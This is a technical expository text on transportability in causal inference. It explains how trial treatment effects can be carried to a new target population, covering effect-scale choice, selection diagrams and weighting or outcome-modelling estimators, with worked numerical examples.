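Treating one person can also affect another. *Evaluating Policy Effects under Network Interference without Network Information* (Hoshino, 2025) considers an experiment in which rice farmers in China attended information sessions about weather insurance, and the sessions influenced other farmers through their social networks. The effect of interest is the difference in outcomes between giving the sessions to everyone and giving them to nobody.

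Suppose that attending a session makes a farmer 10 percentage points more likely to buy insurance, plus 2 points for each friend who attends. If everyone attends, the effect is 20 points for a farmer with five friends and 16 for a farmer with three, even if the two are the same age and have the same amount of land. Hoshino assumes that the relation between sessions, friends, covariates and purchases is the same in source and target. Even so, the source's data and the target's covariates are not enough to determine the target's effect, because the number of friends is an effect modifier that has not been measured in the target. Features of a whole network are harder to deal with, because they do not vary within a source that consists of one network. Hoshino concludes that carrying results to another network would then require further assumptions about that network's structure.

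In discussing herd immunity, *Quantification of vaccine waning as a challenge effect* (2024) points out that interference may be almost absent from a vaccine trial and appear only when a programme starts. Suppose 10% of unvaccinated trial participants catch a disease, as do 5% of vaccinated ones. If a national programme then halves everyone's exposure, and risk is proportional to exposure, the risks fall to 5% and 2.5%. A person's own vaccination now lowers her risk by 2.5 percentage points instead of 5, but the programme as a whole lowers a vaccinated person's risk by 7.5 points, from 10% to 2.5%. Anyone forecasting the effect in the target population has to specify which of these effects they mean.

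### Differences in measurement

Adamson and colleagues assume that both settings measure outcomes in the same way. If the target's mobility test gives everyone 3 extra points, the error cancels in Y(1) − Y(0), but a proportional error changes the measured effect. For example, a hospital that missed one recovery in five would record the younger patients' rise from 50% to 70% as a rise from 40% to 56%, which reduces the measured effect from 20 percentage points to 16.

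The definition of an outcome matters for the same reason. In the opioid trial, a week with a missing urine sample counted as a week of opioid use. A clinic that counted only positive tests would report fewer relapses, and the difference between the two drugs would change if patients on one drug missed more samples than patients on the other.

The same covariate can also mean different things in the two populations. If one hospital identifies diabetes with a blood test and another asks the patient, people with the same recorded X may differ in whether they have diabetes. Part of the conditional term would then come from how diabetes was recorded, and a common definition could remove that part without any change in how patients respond.

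### Shifts in levels and shifts in effects

All of these mechanisms can change outcomes without changing the effect. Write Δ_1(x) for the amount by which the average treated outcome at x is higher in the target than in the source, and Δ_0(x) for the same difference in the untreated outcome. Then

τ_Q(x) − τ_P(x) = Δ_1(x) − Δ_0(x).

If both Δs are 5 points, the CATE is unchanged. It was also unchanged for the older patients who recovered less often at the second hospital with or without the drug. A model fitted to the source's data would predict outcomes that are, on average, 5 points too low for the target, but an estimate of the treatment effect from the same data could still be correct.

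This gives two versions of the transportability assumption. The weaker one is that the CATE is the same in both populations, which makes the conditional term zero. The stricter one is that, under each treatment, the average outcome given X is the same in both populations, which implies the weaker one. Cao and Yang (2025), in *Heterogeneity-Aware Federated Causal Inference Leveraging Effect-Measure Transportability*, compare the two for a target site borrowing data from other sites, where each site has both treated and untreated people. They assume that no unmeasured variable confounds treatment within a site, and that people of every kind have some chance of getting either treatment. The effect measure can be a difference or a ratio, among others, but it must be injective, meaning that for a given average untreated outcome, two different average treated outcomes cannot produce the same effect.

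They derive the most precise estimator that each assumption allows in large samples. They prove that when the stricter assumption holds, using it gives a lower minimum variance than using only the weaker one. This is because treated patients at other sites then provide direct information about the outcomes of treated patients in the target, whereas under the weaker assumption other sites provide information only about the relation between treated and untreated outcomes. However, relying on the stricter assumption can bias the estimate if outcome levels differ between sites.

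### The scale of the effect

Whether an effect has shifted also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose that, among people with the same x, the risk of a heart attack without treatment is 10% in the source and 20% in the target, and that treatment halves the risk in both. The risk ratio is 0.5 in both populations, so there is no shift on the ratio scale. The risk difference is −5 percentage points in the source and −10 in the target, so the conditional term on the difference scale is −5 points.

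The risk ratio and the risk difference can't both be constant across groups with different untreated risks unless the treatment has no effect on risk. If b is the risk without treatment, a constant ratio r makes the treated risk rb, and a constant difference d makes it b + d. These are equal at two different values of b only if r = 1 and d = 0.

*A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) gives formulas for calculating the treated risk from a baseline risk and an effect. The table applies four of them to the example. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The survival ratio compares the chances of avoiding the event.

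| Measure assumed to carry over | Value in the source | Treated risk in the target | Risk difference in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | −5 points | 15.0% | −5.0 points |
| Risk ratio | 0.50 | 10.0% | −10.0 points |
| Odds ratio | 0.47 | 10.6% | −9.4 points |
| Survival ratio | 1.06 | 15.6% | −4.4 points |

Every row uses the same trial and baseline risks, yet the largest forecast is more than twice the smallest. An analyst who prefers one of the three ratios can still forecast a risk difference, but needs to know the target's untreated risk.

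Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, ask which measure is easiest to carry over. They write the average untreated outcome as b(x) and the average treated outcome as b(x) + m(x), where m(x) is the CATE. The average risk difference is then the average of m(x), whatever b(x) is. The overall risk ratio is 1 + E[m(X)]/E[b(X)], which depends on the baseline. They prove that among "collapsible" measures, for which the population's effect is a weighted average of the effects in its groups, the risk difference is essentially the only one that separates the effect from the baseline both within groups and in the whole population.

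Carrying a risk difference from one population to another requires adjusting only for covariates that both modify the difference and have a different distribution in the target population. In one simulation, six covariates affected the outcome, three of these also modified the effect, and four differed in distribution between the populations. Adjusting for the two covariates that both modified the effect and differed between the populations was enough for the risk difference, but the other effect measures required adjusting for all four that differed.

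But this advantage disappears if m(x) itself depends on the baseline. Colnet and colleagues illustrate the problem with Russian roulette. Playing it kills one person in six, but it adds deaths only among people who would otherwise have survived. The risk difference is therefore (1 − b)/6, or 15 points when the baseline risk of death, b, is 10% and 10 points when it is 40%. The survival ratio is 5/6 in both cases. Here anything that changes the baseline risk also modifies the risk difference, so the survival ratio is easier to carry over. For treatments that only prevent an event, the risk ratio is easier to carry over for the same reason. In their example of drugs for high blood pressure, the risk ratio for stroke is 0.6 among both lower-risk and higher-risk patients, while the risk difference is −0.6 points in the lower-risk group and −8 in the higher-risk group.

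A causal diagram shows which variables affect the outcome, but, as Adamson and colleagues point out, it does not specify the scale on which those variables modify the effect.

In *Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures*, Robertson, Wen and colleagues (2026) carried the results of a lung-cancer screening trial with 51,274 participants to Americans who met its main entry criteria, using 951 respondents to a national health survey. The trial compared low-dose CT scans with chest X-rays, and 6.8% of the X-ray group died over six years. Adjusting for age, smoking, illnesses and other covariates raised the predicted risk of death for the target population to 8.7%, but the observed risk among the unscreened survey respondents was 15.0%. The respondents had no X-rays, but this is unlikely to explain the difference, because an earlier trial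 had found that X-ray screening did not reduce deaths.

So the stricter assumption, that outcomes given the covariates are the same in both populations, clearly fails here. The CATE might still be the same, in which case the adjusted risk difference of −0.62 points would be right. Robertson and colleagues instead assumed that the risk ratio given the covariates carries over. They applied the trial's ratios to the survey's baseline risks and got a risk difference of −1.23 points, compared with −0.53 in the trial. The covariate term would then be −0.09 points and the conditional term −0.61, although the conditional term's confidence interval runs from −1.34 to 0.22.

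They call their result more plausible because it matches the observed baseline risk, but it has to match, since the method takes that risk from the survey. Nobody in the survey had CT screening, so the data cannot show whether the ratio or the difference carries over.

Doctors often assume a constant risk ratio. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009) note in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment* that this assumption has an empirical basis but no theoretical one. Their own model predicts that patients at moderate risk benefit most, whereas a constant ratio implies that those at the highest risk do. A 2024 study by Murad and colleagues, cited in *Transporting summary measures of relative effects from randomised trials* (2026), also weakens the empirical basis, because it found that relative effects often fail to carry over between populations with different baseline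 risks.

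## When is it reasonable to assume that the conditional part is zero?

The second hospital's forecast of a 9.5-point effect relied on an assumption about how its own patients would respond to the drug. The table lists four assumptions that would justify such a forecast, from strongest to weakest. Each one implies those below it.

| What source and target share | What one can forecast for the target |
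|---|---|
| The distribution of potential outcomes given X | The whole spread of outcomes, such as the share of patients who need over a month to recover |
| The average outcome given X, with and without treatment | Average outcomes, and the average effect on any scale |
| The CATE | The ATE, both overall and in any group that X defines |
| Only the average of the CATE over the target's covariates | The overall ATE |

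Any of these conditions makes the hybrid effect equal to the target's ATE, as long as the trial is sound and there is overlap. The weaker conditions do not imply the stronger ones. If untreated patients of a certain age all recover in 10 days at one hospital, but half recover in 5 days and half in 15 at another, the average is the same but the distributions differ. The CATE can also match when the average outcomes differ, as it did for older patients at the two hospitals.

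Degtiar and Rose give the strongest version as the standard assumption, but note that an equal CATE is enough when the aim is to estimate the ATE. *Estimating the Effect of a Low Nicotine Standard on Smoking Behavior* (2026) uses the weaker assumption to forecast an effect in the American population from several trials. It assumes that the average effect given the covariates is the same in every trial and in the target population. Because this assumption also rules out differences between the trials, the trial data could contradict it.

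### When only the average matches

The exercise course shows why the weakest assumption is a poor basis for a forecast. In one version, young people gain 2 points in the source and 5 in the target, while old people gain 6 in the source and 4 in the target. These differences cancel out in the target, where 60% of people are old, so the source's CATE correctly forecasts an ATE of 4.4 points, and a trial in the target would match the forecast.

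In a third city, people respond as they do in the target, but only 20% are old. The source's CATE gives a forecast of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 points, while the true effect is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8 points. The forecast was exactly right in the target, but here it is too low by about two fifths. Relying on the source's CATE would also mislead the target city if the course had room for only one age group, because old people gain more in the source but young people gain more in the target.

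If s is the share of old people, the average difference between the CATEs is 3(1 − s) − 2s = 3 − 5s, which is zero only when s is 60%. A city would have that age mix only by coincidence. So in practice, a good reason to expect a zero conditional term is almost always a reason to expect the same CATE in both populations.

### Unconfounded location

The strongest assumption is that, among people with the same covariates, where they live is unrelated to their potential outcomes. Hotz and colleagues named it "unconfounded location" by analogy with non-randomised studies, where analysts often make the same assumption about who gets the treatment.

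The two claims have the same form but need different covariates. Comparing trainees with non-trainees requires the characteristics that affect both earnings and the decision to enrol, while comparing two cities requires those that affect earnings and differ between the cities' residents. Randomising the training removes confounding due to enrolment but not confounding due to location. Only assigning people to cities at random would guarantee unconfounded location, and Hotz and colleagues point out that picking the city for the first trial at random isn't enough.

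The assumption that the conditional part is zero is also called "no macro-effects", because it fails when something about a whole place changes the effect. A training course might raise earnings more in a city than in a farming region, even for identical trainees, because employers in the two places want different skills. Everyone in a region shares the same local economy, so there is no overlap in this variable and reweighting cannot adjust for it. Its influence can be modelled with data from several places, but only crudely. For example, data from two places with different unemployment rates can support only a straight-line fit.

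The assumption is therefore easier to defend when the earlier trial was recent and took place somewhere similar. Hotz and colleagues also recommend adjusting for past values of the outcome, such as earnings before the programme, because local conditions probably affected those too.

### Selection diagrams

None of this tells an analyst which covariates to adjust for. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed a graphical method for deciding. They complained that the literature mostly listed ways in which generalising could go wrong and rarely stated when it was justified. Researchers, they wrote, prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Their method has four steps:

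1. Draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, including causes that nobody measured. Both populations share this diagram.
2. For each variable, ask whether the process that determines it might differ between the populations. If so, add a "selection node", S, with an arrow into that variable.
3. Delete all arrows into the treatment, because in an experiment the researchers decide who gets it.
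4. Check whether adjusting for the covariates blocks every remaining path from a selection node to the outcome.

A path can follow arrows in either direction. Adjusting for a variable on the path usually blocks it. The exception is a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path both point into. A collider blocks the path unless you adjust for it or for something it affects. For example, the results of two coin tosses are independent, but if you know that at least one coin landed tails and you see heads on one, you know that the other is tails.

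Covariates that pass the check are called "S-admissible". People with the same values of these covariates have the same distribution of outcomes under each treatment in both populations. This conclusion depends on the selection nodes the analyst left out, because leaving one out means assuming that some process works the same way in both populations.

Pearl and Bareinboim imagine applying the results of a Los Angeles trial to New York, where people are older. Age affects both the outcome and who seeks treatment. Only the age distribution differs between the cities, so the diagram has one selection node, pointing to age. After step 3, the only path from that node to the outcome is S → age → outcome, and adjusting for age blocks it. The analyst can therefore average the trial's age-specific effects over New York's age distribution, which gives the usual hybrid effect. The same adjustment would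 work if New Yorkers were also more inclined to take the treatment. That difference would add a selection node pointing to the treatment, but step 3 would remove its arrow.

Adjustment fails if the studies recorded language skills instead of age. Suppose both cities have the same age distribution, but New Yorkers acquire these skills younger. Skills have no effect on the outcome and are related to it only because age affects both. Skills are then a collider on the path S → skills ← age → outcome, so the path is blocked unless we adjust for them. The unadjusted Los Angeles result therefore applies to New York.

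Suppose half the people in each city are old, and the treatment adds 2 points for young people and 6 for old people. The ATE is then 4 points in both cities. In Los Angeles, 75% of old people and 25% of young people are fluent, so the CATE is 5 points for fluent people and 3 for the rest. In New York, 75% of both age groups are fluent, so fluency is unrelated to age and the CATE is 4 points for both fluent and non-fluent people. Reweighting the Los Angeles trial to match New York's fluency rate gives 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 3 = 4.5 points, which is worse than the unadjusted estimate of 4 points, which is correct for New York.

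If fluency also affected the outcome, say because patients had to follow written instructions, then not adjusting for it would fail as well, because the path S → skills → outcome would be open. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) discusses a diagram in which adjusting for a covariate opens a path, and adds that in general no other method can carry the effect across in that diagram either. In the example here, measuring age and adjusting for both age and fluency would solve the problem.

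Data on treatment, outcome and fluency cannot show which diagram is right, so the analyst has to know how the populations came to differ. Pearl and Bareinboim note that any data that fit the diagram for language skills also fit one in which the covariate plays the same role as age and adjustment is correct.

### Covariates that the treatment affects

Covariates measured after treatment starts require a different formula. Suppose a drug prevents heart attacks partly by lowering cholesterol. Without the drug, 80% of people in both populations have high cholesterol. With it, the share falls to 30% in the source and 50% in the target. In both populations, the risk of a heart attack without the drug is 20% for people with high cholesterol and 10% for people with normal cholesterol, and the drug lowers the risk by another 2 percentage points at either cholesterol level.

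The selection node points to cholesterol, and adjusting for cholesterol blocks its path to the outcome, so cholesterol is S-admissible. But the usual reweighting would average the effects at each cholesterol level. These are both −2 points, so the answer would be −2 whatever the weights, and it would leave out everything the drug achieves by lowering cholesterol. The correct calculation uses the target's cholesterol levels under each treatment separately:

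risk with the drug = 0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 8% = 13%

risk without it = 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%.

The drug's effect in the target is therefore −5 points, compared with −7 in the source. To calculate this, we need to know how the drug changes cholesterol in the target. We could learn that from a short trial that measures only cholesterol, or from ordinary records if nothing else influenced both cholesterol and who took the drug. *Causal inference methods for combining randomized trials and observational studies* (2020) notes that S-admissibility is equivalent to the usual assumption about potential outcomes when all covariates precede treatment, but that the two can differ in cases like this one.

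### Where diagrams are too strict

*Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016) points out that selection diagrams guarantee equal distributions of outcomes, and so equal effects on every standard scale. That is more than the ATE requires. For example, if nobody knows why older patients recover less often at the second hospital, the diagram needs a selection node pointing directly to recovery. No covariate can block that arrow, even though the CATE is the same at both hospitals.

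Pearl and Bareinboim treat every variable as a possible effect modifier, and acknowledge that further assumptions, for example that certain variables do not interact, would justify carrying over more results. So a diagram that passes the check supports the transportability assumption, but the assumption can still hold if the diagram fails. When the diagram is unknown, *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) proposes a Bayesian method for finding S-admissible covariates.

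### What data from the target can test

Researchers could learn nothing about the CATE from a complete list of the second hospital's patients, with their ages and diagnoses, because the list would be equally consistent with a true effect of 7.4 points and the forecast of 9.5. A better trial would not help either. Asiaee and colleagues observe that the assumption can fail even when researchers have carefully controlled who enters the trial and who gets the treatment.

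Outcomes of untreated patients in the target are more informative. One can reweight the trial's control group to match the target's covariates and compare its average outcome with that of the untreated patients there. But the comparison tests the level of the outcome and not the effect, as two versions of the second hospital show:

| Patients aged 65 and over | Recover without the drug | Recover with it | Effect |
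|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 30% | 35% | 5 points |
| Second hospital, version A | 30% | 32% | 2 points |
| Second hospital, version B | 20% | 25% | 5 points |

Untreated patients can have the same outcomes in both populations even though the effect has changed, as in version A, or different outcomes even though it hasn't, as in version B. A mismatch disproves the two strongest assumptions in the first table, but the CATE may still be the same. Robertson and colleagues found such a mismatch in their lung-cancer screening study.

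A match is still mildly encouraging, since many unmeasured modifiers, such as general frailty, would also affect untreated patients. Others would not show up, such as a gene that changes how the body processes a drug but may make no difference to people who never take it.

Small samples also pass an ordinary significance test easily, because the test's starting assumption is that the groups match. Degtiar and Rose describe 2015 work by Hartman and colleagues that uses equivalence tests, which require evidence that any difference is small. They also warn that a failed comparison may only mean that the weights were poor or another assumption was wrong.

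Hotz and colleagues used data on 7,916 women in Arkansas, Baltimore, San Diego and Virginia. Every location had treated and untreated groups, so they could test in two steps. They first compared the controls, who had no access to the programmes' services, so the control condition was the same everywhere. Location was confounded if controls with similar characteristics had different outcomes across locations. If the controls' outcomes matched but the trainees' did not, the training itself must have differed. Differences in training were a real possibility, since the programmes cost between $118 and $953 per trainee.

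Each of the 519 San Diego controls who had worked in the previous year was matched to the most similar control elsewhere, based on 12 characteristics. The same was done for the other groups and places. Matching removed many of the differences among women with recent work experience, but was less successful for women without any. It worked about as well for trainees as for controls, so differences between the programmes seemed to matter little in many of the locations.

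However, the second step needs treated outcomes from the target, and anyone with data from both arms there can estimate the target's CATE directly. The test is most useful as a trial run for a fifth city that has no programme yet, and its relevance depends on how similar that city is to the other four.

### Using untreated outcomes in the forecast

Some recent methods use the target's untreated outcomes to make the forecast itself. In *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population under transportability assumptions*, Dahabreh, Robertson and Steingrimsson (2022) assume that the ratio of treated to untreated average outcomes, given the covariates, is the same in both populations. They can then apply the trial's ratios to the target's untreated outcomes, as in the lung-cancer screening study.

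Control data can make it necessary to choose a scale. If the trial finds an effect at some x, and untreated people with that x do worse in the target, the ratio and the difference cannot both carry over. The data do not show which one changes. Dahabreh and colleagues find no logical reason to prefer the ratio in general and recommend deciding case by case. In the lung-screening study, the estimated risk ratio was 0.92 under both sets of assumptions, and only the absolute risks and their difference depended on the choice.

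An analyst who assumes an equal CATE can forecast the ATE without untreated outcomes. But *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* shows that untreated outcomes make it possible to express the effect in other ways, such as a ratio. In version B above, 20% recover without the drug, and adding 5 points gives 25%, a ratio of 1.25. At the first hospital, the ratio is 35/30, or about 1.17.

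These methods work best when nobody in the target has had the treatment, as with CT screening in the survey. If some people already get it, those who don't may be unusual, for example because doctors chose the strongest patients for treatment. Dahabreh and colleagues then need to assume that, given the covariates, people who go untreated have the same average untreated outcome as everyone else. The covariates used here can include some recorded only in the target, but the assumption is still untestable.

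Ung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing external comparator groups via transportability in mean or in effect measure*, apply the same ideas to two trials of psoriasis drugs. One compared etanercept with ustekinumab, and the other compared ustekinumab with a placebo. The aim is to compare etanercept with a placebo among people like those in the etanercept trial. Suppose that 60% of patients in that trial improve on etanercept and 70% on ustekinumab, and that in the placebo trial, after reweighting, 65% improve on ustekinumab and 5% on the placebo. (These figures are invented.)

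If average outcomes carry over, etanercept's advantage over the placebo is 60 − 5 = 55 points. If only differences carry over, ustekinumab's advantage over the placebo is 65 − 5 = 60 points in both trials, and etanercept does 10 points worse than ustekinumab, so its advantage is 50 points. The second calculation doesn't assume that ustekinumab patients do equally well in both trials, so a difference between their outcomes in the two trials is not evidence against it.

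Other methods make less specific assumptions about how the populations differ. Gechter (2015), in *Generalizing Social Experiments*, calculates a range of possible effects that widens as untreated outcomes in the two places differ more. Bateni, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Treatment Effect Transportability across Heterogeneous Sites*, look for a transformation that turns the source's untreated outcomes into the target's, then apply it to the source's treated outcomes. As with measurement errors, adding the same amount to every outcome leaves the effect unchanged, but scaling the outcomes changes it.

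This replaces unconfounded location with the assumption that the same transformation works for treated and untreated patients. Bateni and colleagues consider it plausible when the hospitals differ in ways that affect everyone, such as the quality of nursing or how often staff follow up. It is less plausible when the hospitals give different doses, or when patients at one hospital are more likely to stop taking the drug, because neither difference would show up in data on untreated patients.

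## How is each part estimated, and what data does that take?

The covariate term compares two averages of the source's CATE, so it can be estimated from a trial in the source and covariate data from the target, without the transportability assumption. Lu and colleagues identify the hybrid effect under three conditions: random assignment in the source, some chance of either treatment for every kind of person there, and overlap.

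The conditional term is the target's ATE minus the hybrid effect, so estimating it also requires outcomes from comparable treated and untreated people in the target, usually from a second trial, but not the target's CATE. If the second hospital published only its average effect of 7.4 points and its age mix, the first hospital could subtract its own hybrid estimate of 9.5 from 7.4 to get −2.1.

| Data from the target | What one can estimate, given a trial in the source |
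|---|---|
| Covariates (for some methods, only their averages) | The covariate term |
| Covariates and treated outcomes | The covariate term, and the conditional term if untreated outcomes given X are on average the same in both populations |
| Covariates, treated outcomes and untreated outcomes | Both terms |

The middle row applies when everyone in the target already takes the drug. Burman, Gamalo and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport*, take the average treated outcome from the target and the untreated one from the trial. For the second hospital, the trial's recovery rates imply that 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 30 = 36% of patients would recover without the drug. If older patients at that hospital recover 30% of the time without the drug and 32% with it, then 43.4% of all patients recover on the drug, and 43.4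 − 36 gives the correct effect of 7.4 points. If the older patients' rates are instead 20% and 25%, only 38.5% of all patients recover on the drug. The method then gives an effect of 2.5 points when the true effect is 9.5, and the estimated conditional term is −7 points instead of zero.

Chiu and Dahabreh (2026), in *Comparing randomized trials*, address the last row by comparing one trial's own effect with the effect carried over to its population from the other trial. Both effects are averages over the same covariates, so covariate shift cannot explain a difference between them. *A Statistical Framework for Understanding Causal Effects that Vary by Treatment Initiation* (2025) uses the same approach to compare patients who became eligible for a treatment at different times. One could also compare the two CATEs at each x, which would reveal differences that cancel in the average. Chiu and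 Dahabreh note that these comparisons can be unstable when there are many covariates or little overlap, which is arguably why most studies compare averages.

### Outcome models and weights

Suppose that the first hospital's trial gave the drug to half of each age group, with these results:

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 280 of 400 | 200 of 400 |
| 65 and over | 35 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

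Outcome modelling estimates the hybrid effect in three steps:

1. Fit a model g_1(x) that predicts the outcomes of treated source patients from their covariates, and a model g_0(x) for untreated ones.
2. Apply both models to each of the m people in the target sample.
3. Average the differences: hybrid effect = (1/m) Σ_j [g_1(x_j) − g_0(x_j)].

With age group as the only covariate, the models are just the recovery rates in the table. They predict that 45.5% of the second hospital's patients would recover with the drug and 36% without it, a difference of 9.5 percentage points.

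Weighting uses a model of who is in which population instead of a model of outcomes:

1. Combine the source and target samples, and fit a model for the probability p(x) that a person with covariates x comes from the source. Logistic regression is the usual choice.
2. Calculate the density ratio, w(x) = [(1 − p(x)) / p(x)] × (n_P / n_Q), where n_P and n_Q are the two sample sizes.
3. In each arm of the trial, calculate the weighted average outcome, Σ w(x_i) y_i / Σ w(x_i), and subtract the untreated average from the treated one.

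For the treated patients this is (280 × 0.375 + 35 × 3.5) / (400 × 0.375 + 100 × 3.5) = 227.5 / 500, or 45.5% again. Some versions divide by a fixed number of people instead of by the sum of the weights. These versions can produce impossible results, such as a recovery rate above 100%, when the weights vary a lot.

The doubly robust estimator combines the two methods. For treated outcomes it is

average of g_1(x) over the target + weighted average of y − g_1(x) over treated source patients.

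Suppose the analyst leaves age out of the outcome model, so that g_1 predicts the trial's overall rate of 63% for everyone. The model is then 7 points too low for younger patients and 28 too high for older ones. With the right weights, the average correction is 0.3 × 7 − 0.7 × 28 = −17.5 points, which brings the estimate from 63% to the correct 45.5%. If the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the errors average zero within each age group, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too. Double robustness doesn't help with conditional shift, because it applies only to estimates of the hybrid effect.

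### Balancing the covariates directly

A good model of p(x) can still produce weights that fail to match the covariates in a particular sample. Entropy balancing skips the model and solves for weights that match. The analyst chooses some features of the covariates, such as age, age squared and sex, and looks up their averages in the target. A computer then finds the positive weights closest to equal that reproduce those averages in each arm of the trial. "Closest" means minimising Σ w_i log w_i, and the solution always has the form

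w_i ∝ exp(λ_1 φ_1(x_i) + λ_2 φ_2(x_i) + …),

where the φs are the features and the λs take whatever values make the averages match. With age group as the only feature, this gives 0.375 and 3.5 again.

Because the method uses only averages, the second hospital would not have to share individual records. Sheng, Sun and Huang (2026) point out in *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* that published averages also come from samples, and derive a standard error that accounts for the sampling error in those averages.

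In large samples, entropy balancing gives the right hybrid effect if either the CATE or the logarithm of the density ratio is a linear function of the chosen features. Otherwise it can miss a shift completely. Suppose half the people in each population are old and half have diabetes. In the source the two are unrelated, so 25% of people are old and diabetic, while in the target 40% are. A drug adds 8 points for people who are both and does nothing for anyone else. The true hybrid effect is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 points. But the averages for age and diabetes already match, so balancing them leaves the weights equal and gives 0.25 × 8 = 2 points, even in large samples.

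Sheng and colleagues also found, in simulations of average outcomes, that the bias did not shrink with sample size when an unbalanced interaction drove the covariate shift. Their alternative lets the analyst include the interaction in a model of the density ratio and estimate its coefficient from whatever averages have been published for the target. The method works if the model has the right form.

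Exact balance may also be impossible. No set of positive weights on people aged 20 to 60 gives an average age of 65, and such problems become common as the number of features grows. Chattopadhyay, Cohn and Zubizarreta (2022), in *One-step weighting to generalize and transport treatment effect estimates*, therefore allow each average to miss its target by a chosen tolerance. Among the weights within the tolerances, they pick those with the smallest sum of squares. Lu and colleagues instead minimise the imbalance plus a penalty proportional to the sum of squared weights. With a very large penalty, the weights become equal and the estimate is the unadjusted trial result.

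### The price of uneven weights

Both methods keep the squares small because of a simple formula. If every outcome has variance σ² and the weights add up to 1, the variance of the weighted average is σ² Σ w_i². An unweighted average of n outcomes has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would provide the same precision. For weights with any total, it is

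effective sample size = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

Of every ten patients from the first hospital, eight are younger and two are older. Their weights add up to 8 × 0.375 + 2 × 3.5 = 10, and the squared weights add up to 8 × 0.14 + 2 × 12.25 = 25.6. The effective sample size is 100 / 25.6, or 3.9, so the trial of 1,000 patients has an effective sample size of about 390 after reweighting. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients had been older, each of those 20 would have a weight of 35, and the effective sample size would be about 41.

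Sampling error can then be larger than the terms being estimated. Suppose the second hospital also ran a trial with 1,000 patients, half of each age group on the drug, and the observed rates matched the true ones. If we treat the age mixes as known, the 95% confidence intervals would be −14.8 to −0.2 points for the covariate term of −7.5 and about −13 to +9 points for the conditional term of −2.1, so two fairly large trials would not be enough to determine whether the conditional term was positive or negative.

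However, a high effective sample size does not guarantee a good adjustment. Equal weights give an effective sample size of all 1,000 patients but leave the estimate unadjusted at 17 points.

In the welfare-to-work study, Lu and colleagues gave up about 70% of the effective sample size to remove 80% of the imbalance between the treated groups and the target. The median site's sample size fell from 729 people to an effective 181, and the smallest effective sample was 18.

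### Which estimator fails when

In *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018) compared the estimators in simulations. In one setting, about 200 people from a cohort of 2,000 joined a trial, and an effect modifier strongly influenced who joined. Every model had the correct form.

| | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Trial result without adjustment | 0.77 | 0.08 |
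| Weighting, not divided by the sum of the weights | 0.00 | 4.45 |
| Weighting, divided by the sum of the weights | 0.06 | 1.13 |
| Outcome modelling | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Doubly robust (three versions) | 0.00 | 0.15–0.26 |

The unadjusted result has a mean squared error (squared bias plus variance) of 0.67, so both kinds of weighting did worse here than ignoring the shift. The weights gave a few unusual participants a large influence, and those participants' outcomes varied a lot because all three covariates affected the outcome. The other estimators predict the variation due to the covariates and remove it.

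Lu and colleagues got nearly the opposite ranking in simulations built on the welfare-to-work data, with 23 covariates and 59 sites. Outcome modelling and the doubly robust estimator had errors about ten times as large as those of the other methods. They traced this to sites that overlapped poorly with the target population. A regression makes predictions even for kinds of people who are rare in its data, and its output doesn't mark these predictions as extrapolations. The doubly robust estimator starts from the same predictions and corrects them with weights that are largest where the source has the fewest people. Approximate balancing did best over a range of penalties. Its bias was lowest with almost no penalty, but its overall error was lowest with a moderate one.

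When p(x) is small, a small error in estimating it can also change the weight a lot. If the true probability of being in the source is 2% and the model estimates 1%, the weight (the odds against being in the source) rises from 49 to 99. Chattopadhyay and colleagues note that multiplying these weights by weights based on the chance of treatment makes extreme values more likely. That chance is known in a simple randomised trial, but in an observational study the analyst has to estimate it too.

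It therefore makes sense to try several methods, as Dahabreh and colleagues did with a trial of coronary artery surgery that 780 of 2,099 eligible patients agreed to join. Surgery lowered the 10-year risk of death by 3.0 percentage points among participants. For the patients who declined, outcome modelling gave a reduction of 1.3 points, weighting 1.9 and the doubly robust estimators 1.4. These similar estimates suggest that the choice of model mattered little, but the 95% intervals all ran from a reduction of more than 7 points to an increase of more than 4.

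Analysts usually check overlap by plotting p(x) for both samples. In *Estimating the Effect of a Low Nicotine Standard on Smoking Behavior*, for example, the values in the trials covered the whole range found in the target. If the study values don't cover the target's range, one option is to reweight on fewer covariates. *Efficient transport and generalization of survival treatment effects* (2026) reweights only on known effect modifiers, which reduces variance but risks bias if the list is incomplete. Another option is to change the target population. *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) does this for only some of the covariates, so that the adjusted target still resembles the population of interest. If the second hospital leaves out its patients over 85, the two terms explain the gap only for the remaining patients, and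 the over-85s' contribution to the hospital's ATE needs to be reported separately.

### A four-part split for replications

When two experiments disagree, chance is often part of the reason. In their 2023 paper on replications, Jin and colleagues separate it from three other parts. Their method needs individual records from two randomised experiments that use the same design and the same regression to estimate the effect. With the original as source and the replication as target, and every gap written as replication minus original, it works as follows:

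1. **Covariate shift.** Use entropy balancing to make each arm of the replication match the corresponding arm of the original on chosen features of the covariates. Subtract the reweighted effect from the replication's unweighted effect.
2. **Mediation shift.** Reweight the replication again so that it also matches the original on the mediators in each arm. Subtract the new effect from the one in step 1.
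3. **Sampling variability.** Set this to zero if both studies were preregistered. Chance still widens the intervals, but it favours neither direction.
4. **Residual factors.** Subtract the first three parts from the observed gap.

The covariate part is the covariate term, calculated with the target's CATE held fixed. The mediation and residual factors together make up the conditional term, because a change in how people take up a treatment changes the effect among people with the same X.

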